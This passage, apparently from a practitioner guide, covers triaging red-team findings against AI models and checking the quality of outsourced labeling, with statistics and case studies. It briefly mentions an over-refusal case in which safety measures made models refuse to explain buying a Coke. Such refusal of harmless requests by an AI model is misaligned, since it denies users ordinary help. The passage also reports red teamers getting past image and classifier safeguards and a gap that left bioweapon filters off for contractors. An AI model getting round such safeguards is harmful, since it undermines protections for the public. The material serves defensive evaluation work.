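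The brief should also define severity levels before any findings come in. People and systems that find flaws may overrate them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis of software flaws found by Claude. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the programmers responsible for the software gave those ratings to 51.3%. Each level should have a consequence, such as "high means the release waits until a retest succeeds". Otherwise, a manager with a launch date to meet will be tempted to call a serious finding "medium".

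### Turning a finding into a repair

*Triage* means sorting incoming reports and deciding what to do about each one. The buyer's staff have to reproduce each failure, remove duplicate reports, rate the severity, find the cause, fix it and retest.

Suppose a red teamer reports that a health assistant, asked a question in Portuguese, recommended a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. To reproduce the failure, an engineer needs the exact conversation, the model version and a list of the tools that were on. Longpre and a group of security and AI specialists have designed a standard report form for collecting these details. Even with a complete report, the failure may not recur, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the assistant gives the dangerous dose in 12% of runs, an engineer who tries once will miss the problem 88% of the time. An engineer who tries ten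 times will miss it 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰), and one who tries fifty times will almost certainly see it.

The engineer then checks whether anyone has already reported the same fault. Matching the wording of reports is not enough, because a Spanish report about a different drug may have the same cause, and an English report of the same wrong dose may have a different one.

Rating the severity takes a pharmacist or doctor as well as an engineer. Microsoft's team sometimes uses AI models to judge outputs, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found these models less reliable in specialized fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. The buyer may also have no policy that covers an output. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a key challenge after a red-teaming campaign, because OpenAI first has to decide whether an existing policy applies and, if none does, whether to write one. A vendor can suggest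 a policy, but the buyer has to decide whether to adopt it.

The next step is to find the cause of the error. If the assistant's search tool had found the dose in an outdated leaflet, retraining the model might not fix the error. Microsoft's team found a serious weakness in an AI video application, caused by an old version of an ordinary software component. The application's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

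Fixing a fault that a red team finds is often another team's job. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the staff to deal with them, so each finding needs a named owner with time to fix it. The owner also has to decide how broad the fix should be. After government testers found one way around its classifiers, Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that attack. That decision required people who knew how the safeguard worked.

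A retest needs enough runs to show how far the failure rate has fallen. If the assistant gives a safe dose in all 50 runs after the repair, the rate has almost certainly fallen from 12%, but it could still be as high as 6%. The engineer would need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. The engineer should also try related questions and check that the repair has not made the assistant useless. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which safety measures made models refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

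A company can also turn a good finding into a permanent test. When red teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, OpenAI built safeguards and an evaluation that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice. The company can rerun that evaluation on later versions without hiring the red team again.

If nobody can reproduce or fix a failure that a red team finds, the buyer won't get a repair it can verify, but it can still disable advice about doses or postpone the release. If it does neither, patients face the same danger as before, and more people know how to trigger the failure.

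### When reports outrun the people checking them

Labs seldom publish what happened to each red-team finding. The best public figures on triage cover flaws in ordinary software, which differ from model misbehavior. The comparison is still informative because in both cases outsiders can produce reports faster than recipients can check them. Software flaws should also be easier to triage. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible and explainable and have a clear severity, while harmful outputs from AI models often lack all three qualities.

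In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and its partners use AI to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source projects to their *maintainers*, the programmers who look after the code, and tracks these reports in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. At the start of November, 217 flaws were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers. A further 193 were waiting to be sent, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

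By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows a higher share, about 12% (629 of 5,087), which still leaves nearly nine in ten reported flaws with no known fix. Cornelißen explains that Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck relied on the status shown in the ledger. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of repairs, and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has some interest in a dramatic conclusion.

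Some of that gap is due to delay. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that more than 4,600 of the ledger's 7,349 entries had appeared since early September, so many maintainers had little time to respond. But the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 over the same two months.

Reports were also piling up before they reached maintainers. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the six outside security firms it engaged to check them had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". It has also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without the independent check, some at their request, which leaves the maintainers to do the checking.

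The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet, show how much work assessing outside reports can take. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), they were receiving three or four security reports a week in September 2025. A team of seven spent anywhere from hours to days assessing each one, and only a small fraction were valid. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 because, it said, the payments gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems (TechRadar, *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*).

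Reports kept flooding in after the payments ended. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg, who leads the project, described a period of about ten new reports a day, roughly twenty times the rate a year earlier. If each report took four hours, triage would occupy five people full time. Later that month, curl began handling less serious reports in public, where anyone could help. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that all the key maintainers were strained and overloaded.

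Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor and were still assessing nine, according to VulnCheck. But curl can't ignore all reports, since it had 13 confirmed flaws to deal with in late October. Better tools won't necessarily reduce the work, because real flaws have to be fixed and announced, while false reports only have to be checked.

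A lab has advantages over curl because it chooses when to hire a red team and can pay people to handle the results. One round of retraining may also fix many findings at once. The percentages from Glasswing therefore don't predict how many red-team findings a lab will fix, but a lab can still learn from how others manage reports of flaws. Cornelißen, who runs a small service that double-checks each flaw and reports it with reproducible evidence, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Anthropic recommends *OSS Scanner*, its service for sending unreviewed reports, only to projects that can already keep up with verified ones. A lab could require reproducible evidence for every finding and pause the search when its own staff fall behind.

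### Estimating how many faults both teams missed

If a buyer hires two red teams, the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many faults remain. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose team A finds 30 faults and team B finds 20, and 12 of them are the same. Team A found 12 of team B's 20 faults, or 60%. If team A also found 60% of all the faults, its 30 imply a total of 50. As a formula:

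N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faults each team found, and m is the number both teams found. Together the teams found 38 different faults (30 + 20 − 12), which leaves about 12 that neither found. With counts this small the estimate is rough, and a total of 60 would also be plausible.

The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every fault is about equally easy to find. Red teams often break both assumptions. If both teams use similar methods, they will find the same easy faults, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low. If the model has another 50 faults that appear only in languages neither team speaks, the true total is 100, but the formula still gives 50. The estimate will be too high if the buyer gives one team the English tests and the other the Tagalog tests, because they will find few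 faults in common. A buyer using the method should assign both teams some of the same parts of the coverage table and let them search separately.

The estimate also depends on recognizing duplicates. If the buyer's staff notice only eight of the 12 shared faults, the estimate rises to 75. If they mistake three pairs of different faults for duplicates, it falls to 40. Only someone who understands what caused each failure can get m right, and neither vendor can do this alone because each normally sees only its own findings.

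### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues argued that using red-teaming to answer every concern about AI safety "verges on security theater", which reassures people without doing much to protect them. They examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover or how to report it. All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether the fixes were adequate. Feffer and colleagues also suspected that a company's own team might never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it often have no power to block it.

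But in every case in the same study, red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may be using it effectively in private. Going ahead with a release can also be right if the developer has fixed the problem. For example, red teamers found a way past the filter for sexual images in OpenAI's DALL-E, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before launch. Practitioners also do not claim that red-teaming proves a system safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the aim is to make attacks more expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues want outsiders to set the thresholds for acceptable risk.

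The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens after the red team reports, which outsiders can rarely see. Feffer and colleagues list questions for anyone running an exercise, and several concern work that only the buyer can do, such as deciding what level of risk is acceptable, who is responsible for the repair, and how to tell whether it worked. A buyer that answers these questions in writing before testing begins, and records which combinations nobody tested, will find it much harder to present a weak exercise as thorough. It also needs someone with the authority to delay a release while a serious finding is still open.

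A manager can check whether red-team findings are being acted on by picking ten serious ones from the last campaign and asking to see the retests. If most have no retest, the buyer should spend its next red-teaming budget on triage.

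## How outsourced data labeling fails

Outsourced labels are harder to check than a red team's findings, which an engineer can reproduce one at a time. A labeling vendor delivers thousands of answers and ratings from people the lab never meets, and nobody can rerun a worker's judgment that one reply was friendlier than another. The worker may have misread the instructions, rushed, lied about a degree, lent the account to someone else or pasted in a chatbot's answer, and all of these can look like ordinary work in the delivered file.

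### From the lab to the worker

A researcher at the lab knows what the data is for and writes instructions for the vendor. The vendor's project manager turns them into a guide and a qualifying test, then passes the work to a subcontractor or to a separate platform, such as Scale AI's Outlier. The worker sees the guide, the pay rate, and one task at a time. Labs often withhold the purpose of the work to keep their methods secret. Workers also have trouble getting questions answered, because they have to ask a manager, who may have to ask the client.

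Outsourced labeling can fail when the client's initial instructions don't say what to exclude. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the labeling firm Sama is closing down. In a January 2023 investigation for TIME, Perrigo described how Sama's work for OpenAI went wrong. OpenAI hired Sama in late 2021 to label violent and sexual text for a safety filter, and early the next year it also asked for images. Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images, some of which it had categorized as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such material and that there had been a miscommunication. Sama said the agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI's instructions about it arrived after the work had begun. Sama then ended all its work for OpenAI, months ahead of schedule. OpenAI could probably have prevented this if someone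 had thought to give Sama a list of what not to collect before it started.

Those contracts also show that a buyer can learn little from the price. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the text labeling, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2.

TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rated answers from Google's Gemini model, had told them to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked, in coding or mathematics for example. Skipping gave raters a way to report that they didn't know the answer. Google then removed that option and required raters to judge the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. The notes could be valuable if somebody at Google reads them. Otherwise, a guess from a rater who lacks the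 relevant expertise counts as much as an expert's opinion.

Paying per task rewards haste. Suppose a vendor pays $10 for a written answer that takes a careful chemist 40 minutes. The chemist earns $15 an hour, while someone who spends ten minutes on each answer earns $60, or $40 if reviewers reject a third of the work. Reviewers paid by the item have the same reason to hurry. Hourly pay instead rewards working slowly, so vendors that pay by the hour often watch workers' screens.

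### Degrees and accounts

A lab that needs expert answers usually relies on the vendor to find the experts, but the vendor may not always use them. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, Antonio Casilli (2025), a sociologist who studies online work, cites a year-long investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored. The investigation found that thousands of well-qualified people recruited by Scale AI as "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. Casilli believes the company hired the tutors as "window dressing" for investors.

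The idleness may have a more innocent explanation, since demand for labeling comes in bursts and vendors recruit ahead of it. Casilli is also a fierce critic who likens the business to a Ponzi scheme, and he mistakenly writes that Meta acquired Scale, when it bought 49%. But whatever the vendor's motive, the résumés in its sales presentation describe the people it has recruited, who may not be the people doing this week's tasks for the buyer.

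A properly vetted worker can still sell their account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training work. One advertisement included a screenshot of an Outlier account's dashboard. Vendors often restrict projects to certain countries or pay more in richer ones, so a European account is worth money to someone elsewhere. After a sale, the vendor's records still show the degree, location and test scores of the person who opened the account.

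The new user may be very good at the job. But a lab that wants to know how Germans would phrase a complaint no longer finds out, and if the task involves talking to an unreleased model, the lab doesn't know who is using the model. AlgorithmWatch shows that the trade exists but doesn't provide a way to estimate how many labels come from it.

### Scale AI's work for Google and Meta

The most detailed public evidence of poor labeling at a major vendor comes from Scale AI's internal documents, which the magazine Inc. reported on in June 2025. The documents cover "Bulba Experts", a program to train Google's AI that Scale was supposed to staff with experts in the relevant fields. According to Futurism's account of the documents, contributors flooded the program between March 2023 and April 2024 with what Scale called "spam", which included gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT.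 Inc. also found that Scale had let in people without properly checking their qualifications.

Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards caught and removed spam before anything went to customers. This does not contradict the central finding, because the documents describe what workers submitted and Scale's reply concerns what Google received. How much bad data got through is not public. Only Google had both the delivered data and a reason to look for faults in it. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, by the investment research firm Sacra. That could mean that the delivered work was good, or that Google wasn't checking it closely.

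The evidence in Meta's case is weaker. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal (Contrary Research). In late August, TechCrunch cited five unnamed people who said the core group in Meta's new superintelligence lab was using data from Mercor and Surge, two of Scale's main rivals. Several also said that researchers there considered Scale's data poor and preferred the other two companies. A Meta spokesperson denied that Scale's product had quality problems.

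Labs commonly buy from several vendors, and Meta had used both rivals before it set up the new group, so the group's use of them proves little. The claim about quality is more serious, but it comes from unnamed insiders and was officially denied. The insiders were in a good position to know, since researchers who train a model on purchased data can see whether the model improves. If they did think the data was poor, a trial before the investment might have revealed the problem for a tiny fraction of the price. Meta may have had other reasons to invest, including hiring Wang.

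Google and OpenAI moved work away from Scale after the deal, and quality seems to have been a secondary reason. Sacra attributes their withdrawal mainly to the risk of giving sensitive work to a company that a competitor half owns. A lab can therefore lose a vendor suddenly even when the labels are good. If only the vendor's staff understand the lab's labeling guides and past decisions, the lab has to start again.

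### Honest mistakes and hidden chatbots

Workers who try hard still get labels wrong. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller searched for errors in the test sets of ten well-known collections of images, text and sound. An algorithm used trained models' predictions to flag likely errors, and crowd workers then reviewed the flagged labels and confirmed that about half were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets. In ImageNet, which had guided a decade of research on image recognition, the figure was about 6%.

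Some of ImageNet's errors came from the question its builders asked workers, which was whether a picture contained a particular object. If a photograph showed a desk with a lamp on it, "yes" was correct for either object, but the dataset recorded only one. More careful workers could not have fixed this. The errors also distorted comparisons between models, because Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to reproduce the mistaken labels. On a corrected test set with somewhat more of the difficult images, a smaller model would have scored higher than a larger one.

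Using experts has not solved the problem. In 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT rechecked fifteen popular tests of language models and found wrong or ambiguous questions even in grade-school arithmetic. The error rate FutureHouse found in Humanity's Last Exam was far higher than the rate in the 2021 study, partly because few people can check the exam's answers.

Since 2022, workers have also been able to use language models to produce plausible text quickly. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarize the abstracts of medical papers. They collected 46 summaries from 44 people. To detect machine-written summaries, they trained a classifier on summaries by ChatGPT and summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed, and they recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted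 text instead of typing it. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

The sample was small and chatbots summarize well, so the rate may have been lower for other work at the time. A larger study by Veselovsky and others, published in 2025, found a similar rate of about 30% when workers had no instructions about chatbots. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to copy and paste cut the rate by about half. But summaries written under that request contained less of the essential information, so a buyer that scored only the content would have preferred the workers who ignored the request.

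Two other studies from 2025 suggest that the problem has persisted and become harder to detect. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using a language model to answer open-ended survey questions. The real share may be higher, since some users may not have admitted it. Sean Westwood built a program that answers surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless respondents and bots. Both studies looked at surveys rather than commercial labeling jobs, but many vendors use the same kinds of check.

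When a chatbot writes labels without the lab's knowledge, the lab pays for human judgment but gets a model's output. The model may be a competitor's or the lab's own, and if it is the lab's own, the lab is training it on the kind of output it already produces. Chatbot labels aren't necessarily a problem when the lab knows about them. Labs openly use models to grade answers, and can then choose the model and measure its mistakes.

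Workers' hidden use of chatbots also undermines the common safeguard of giving the same item to several people. Suppose three workers rate each answer, the majority decides, and each worker has a one-in-three chance of relying on the same chatbot. At least two of the three will be using it on about 26% of the answers (7 in 27). On those answers, the chatbot's rating becomes the majority rating, and the workers' agreement makes it look especially reliable.

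### Eleven months without filters at Anthropic

Labelers often work by talking to a model, so a labeling project also gives thousands of outsiders access to it. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had left this access without an important safeguard for almost a year.

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 per person. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

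Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A vendor hiring people to write good chemistry questions will check that they know chemistry, but it has no particular reason to ask whether they might build a weapon unless the lab tells it what the work gives them access to.

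Traffic on the platforms carried a label meant for internal use, which stopped the filters from blocking anything. Nobody noticed because the label also kept flagged conversations out of the logs and every review process. Staff looking at the usual reports would have seen no alarms from these platforms, just as if all 50,000 people had behaved perfectly. To find the problem, somebody had to go back to the raw transcripts or ask why there were no alarms.

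Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, written while the gap was open, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so it gave no one a reason to ask about them. METR's reviewers worked on other sections of the report and did not see the omission. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which workers were supposed to ask for dangerous things. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had a harmless or harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world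 risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is probably right, but the red-teaming transcripts are a weak point. Anthropic noted that a red-teaming job would have suited an attacker, because requests for dangerous information would have looked like part of the work. Yet these were the contractors' transcripts that staff only sampled, reading 30 of 378. If 34 of them had been real misuse, a random sample of that size would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of missing them all. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people about a week. The review also depended on Claude flagging the right conversations.

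The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was less worried by this gap than by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. Anthropic shares the concern and says the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. It published the details partly so that other developers would look for the same gap, but according to The Next Web, none has released anything comparable about its own safeguards. In spring 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at labeling vendors had used its models for things outside their assigned work.

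### Breaches at labeling vendors

A labeling vendor holds its workers' personal data and its clients' instructions, which show what each lab is trying to teach its models. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept confidential client material and workers' pay details in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly. TechBriefly noted that there was no sign of a breach.

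Hackers took Mercor's data in March 2026 through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI models. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) explains that somebody had planted malicious code in a LiteLLM update, which affected Mercor and other companies. Mercor confirmed the breach to Nolan, who reported it in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

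Mercor's customers reacted differently. Meta stopped work indefinitely, according to two unnamed sources in a Wired report relayed by Benzinga. OpenAI kept its projects running while it checked whether its training data had leaked, and said that the breach did not affect its users' data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also investigated. By July, Mercor was in talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value before the breach, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026). A buyer therefore can't assume that losing clients' secrets will hurt a vendor commercially.

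Workers had less choice about the risk. *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), a summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports at least seven class actions. The exposed data included biometric information and screenshots of workers' computers. Vendors collect such data partly to confirm that the right person is doing the work, so a lab that demands stricter identity checks also increases what a thief could take. The lab should ask how long the vendor keeps the data and whether a check could work without storing it.

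A vendor may also sell similar data to a client's competitors. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two rivals, Scale AI and Micro1, attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The accusers are Mercor's competitors, but labs still have to settle in their contracts whether a vendor may make such sales. A researcher should help draft the clause, because a lawyer may not realize that a detailed grading guide can be worth more to a competitor than the answers graded with it.

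Breaches give labs a reason to tell vendors as little as possible. A lab could divide a project among several companies so that none sees all of it, or remove any hint of the project's purpose from the labeling guide. Both measures make the labels worse, so someone at the lab has to decide for each project which details workers need and which a competitor could use.

### Which failures the buyer had to catch

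Better vendors would have prevented much of this, but several of the worst failures began with the buyer.

| Failure | Who was best placed to prevent it | What it would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish and rushed answers | Vendor | Pay that covers careful work, and reviewers with time to reject bad work |
| Unqualified workers and sold accounts | Vendor | Tests of skill, and identity checks that continue after hiring |
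| Undisclosed chatbots | Vendor, once the buyer has set a rule | A clear policy, and tasks that are hard to paste into a chatbot |
| Stolen or exposed files | Vendor | Ordinary security, with less data kept |
| Illegal images in OpenAI's order from Sama | Buyer | A list of exclusions before collection began |
| Google raters judging unfamiliar subjects | Buyer | A way to answer "I don't know" |
| Anthropic's missing filters | Buyer | A test of the safeguards from a contractor's account |

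The buyer still has to check for the failures in the first four rows, because it can't count on the vendor being good. It can do much of this by inspecting a sample of the delivered work or asking to speak with some of the people who did it. A chemist on the lab's staff could learn a lot from a ten-minute call with someone the vendor describes as a chemist.

Inspecting the labels would not have revealed Anthropic's gap, since the labels may have been excellent. The vendors couldn't have found it either, because they had no way of knowing which filters were supposed to be on. An Anthropic engineer could have found it in a few minutes, with no knowledge of labeling, by logging in as a contractor and sending a harmless test message that the filters should block. But somebody first had to realize that 50,000 people were using the models through a route that the risk assessment had left out.

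## Measuring the quality of delivered labels

Suppose a lab hires a vendor with 50 workers to label 10,000 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe because its own staff can't read them all. The staff must then judge from a few hundred replies whether the batch is good enough to train on, and they have to do some of that work before the vendor starts.

### Guidelines, a pilot and known answers

The lab should write the labeling guidelines itself, because its researchers know what the labels are for. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), which draws on a workshop of more than 30 project managers at the financial data company Bloomberg, recommends that one person own the guidelines and separate clarifications from rule changes. A rule change may force the lab to redo earlier labels, whereas a clarification leaves them valid. For example, if the lab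 decides halfway through a project that medical advice without a warning is unsafe, someone has to recheck every medical reply already labeled.

A small pilot shows where the guidelines are unclear. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, suggest filling it with difficult cases and having experts or project managers label them first. Ordinary workers should then try the same task, because experts may rely on knowledge that the guidelines leave out. Papers that introduce text datasets rarely mention a pilot, and Klie and his coauthors judged quality management subpar in about 30% of the papers they assessed.

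The pilot also gives the lab a stock of *gold items*, tasks whose correct answers it already knows. Tseng and colleagues advise making at least 5% of all tasks gold items, disguising them as ordinary work and replacing them regularly. The lab should insert them itself, because a vendor that knows which items are gold could give them to its best people.

Gold items measure the vendor's error rate better than any one worker's. In a batch of 10,000 with 5% gold items, each worker sees about ten. A worker who gets 20% of labels wrong still has an 11% chance of answering all ten correctly. One who gets only 5% wrong has a 40% chance of missing at least one, so the lab shouldn't drop a worker over a single miss. But if the vendor's true error rate is 8%, the 500 gold answers measure it to within about 2.4 percentage points, provided the workers haven't learned to recognize the gold items.

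The people who write the gold answers have to know more than the workers. If the lab's staff misread their own policy on 5 of 100 gold items, a worker who labels every item correctly scores 95%, while a worker who misreads it the same way scores 100% and may get a bonus.

### Having two people label the same replies

Gold items cover few replies, and usually the clearer ones. The lab can also have two workers label some of the same replies without conferring. In one such test, the two agree on 90% of replies, and each calls 85% of them safe. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people marking replies at random in those proportions would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). *Cohen's kappa*, introduced by the psychologist Jacob Cohen in 1960, corrects for this:

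κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these workers achieved about 61% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Out of every 100 replies, both workers call ten unsafe, and each calls another five unsafe that the other calls safe, so they agree on only half of the 20 replies that either of them found unsafe.

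Whether 0.61 is good enough is a matter of judgment. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes one scale on which it is "substantial" and another, proposed for settings such as clinical laboratories, on which it is only "moderate". Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports that eight raters testing a hospital checklist agreed 97% of the time on one item but had a kappa of 0.027. A lab whose replies are almost all safe could get a similarly low kappa from careful workers, so it should also look at the counts.

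High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since both workers may be following the same mistaken rule. Tseng and colleagues suggest that staff review the disagreements first, because they often reveal an ambiguous guideline, and then check some of the replies on which the workers agreed.

### Accepting or rejecting the batch

When the batch arrives, a reviewer at the lab labels a random sample without seeing the vendor's answers, because people easily accept an answer that is already on the screen. If 16 of 200 labels are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 13%, so a lab with a 10% limit still couldn't tell whether the batch passed. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) found in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that most projects that report an error rate give a single figure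 with no margin of error. With a sample of 100 and a true error rate of 5%, that margin would be about four percentage points either way.

A lab that only needs to decide whether to accept or reject a batch of labels can use *acceptance sampling*. The simplest plan is to accept the batch only if a random sample contains no errors. If 5% of the labels were wrong, 59 randomly chosen labels would all be right only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). A clean sample of 59 therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

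This plan requires few checks but is harsh on good vendors, because it would reject a batch with only 2% errors 70% of the time. A more forgiving plan is to check 230 labels and accept the batch if no more than eight are wrong. It rejects a batch with 2% errors about 4% of the time and accepts one with 5% errors about 18% of the time. The vendor bears the risk that a good batch is rejected and the lab bears the risk that a bad one is accepted, so both should agree on the numbers before work starts.

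Reviewers can often check fewer labels by examining items one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues tested this approach on news text with errors in 6.4% of its sentences. Under a strict standard, the reviewer had to check about 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. The reduction was smaller for film reviews with 2% errors, from 682 reviews to 462, because the quality was close to the borderline between passing and failing.

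Random samples are poor at catching individual workers who do bad work. If one worker guessed on all 200 of their replies, and those made up 2% of the batch, a random sample of 59 replies would have a 30% chance of including none of them. Gold items are much better, since a worker who guesses between two answers has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting ten gold items right.

After a rejection, the lab has to find out why the labels were wrong. If ten of the 16 errors involve the same paragraph of the guidelines, the lab should rewrite that paragraph. If ten come from two workers, the vendor should retrain or replace them. Tseng and colleagues recommend sending workers copies of the items they got wrong, with the rule that applies to each. Once the vendor has redone the work, the lab should check a new random sample, because the vendor will have fixed the errors it was shown.

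### When the reviewer is wrong too

All these calculations assume that the reviewer is right, but reviewers make mistakes as well. On yes/no labels, the vendor and the reviewer disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If v is the vendor's error rate, r is the reviewer's, and the errors are independent, the share of labels on which they disagree is:

v(1 − r) + r(1 − v) = v + r − 2vr

The table applies this to two vendors, one with twice the error rate of the other. The last column gives the number of labels the reviewer would have to check from each vendor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

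| Reviewer's error rate | Disagreement with a vendor at 8% | Disagreement with a vendor at 4% | Labels to check from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 4.0% | about 550 |
| 5% | 12.2% | 8.6% | about 1,100 |
| 20% | 24.8% | 22.4% | about 4,900 |

With the inexpert reviewer, the better vendor appears only 2.4 points better, and the reviewer's own mistakes cause most of the disagreement. A lab that set its limit at 10% disagreement would reject both vendors and accept only one that made the same mistakes as its reviewer.

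If the lab knows r, it can calculate v as (disagreement − r) / (1 − 2r). With a reviewer error rate of 20% and disagreement of 24.8%, this correctly gives 8%. But if the lab believes the reviewer's error rate is 23%, it gets 3.3%, which makes a mediocre vendor look excellent. To measure r accurately, the lab has to test the reviewer on gold items written by someone more expert.

Sending only the disagreements to a specialist is usually cheaper. In a sample of 200 labels, a reviewer with a 20% error rate would disagree with a vendor with an 8% error rate on about 50. The specialist would find that the vendor was wrong on about 13 of those and the reviewer on about 37. The specialist would miss only about three of the vendor's 16 errors, because the reviewer had made the same ones. The lab can therefore use reviewers who aren't experts, as long as it has access to someone who is.

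The independence assumption matters a great deal. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of AI models judge the same statements, and use a standard formula for how often two judges are wrong together. In this section's notation it is:

P(both wrong) = vr + ρ√(v(1 − v) × r(1 − r))

Here ρ is the correlation between the vendor's errors and the reviewer's. In the text answers of pairs of models judging false statements, the correlation between errors averaged about 0.25. If the vendor's workers and the lab's reviewer both relied on chatbots and their errors were this correlated, the vendor with an 8% error rate would show only 19.4% disagreement with the reviewer. It would look better than a vendor with a 4% error rate whose errors were independent of the reviewer's.

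### Estimating reliability without known answers

A lab that has several labels for each reply can estimate how reliable each worker is without knowing any of the right answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. *DAiSEE* (2016), which introduced a collection of labeled videos, sets out the steps:

1. Take the most common label for each item as a first guess at the truth.
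2. Compare each worker's labels with these guesses to estimate the worker's error rate.
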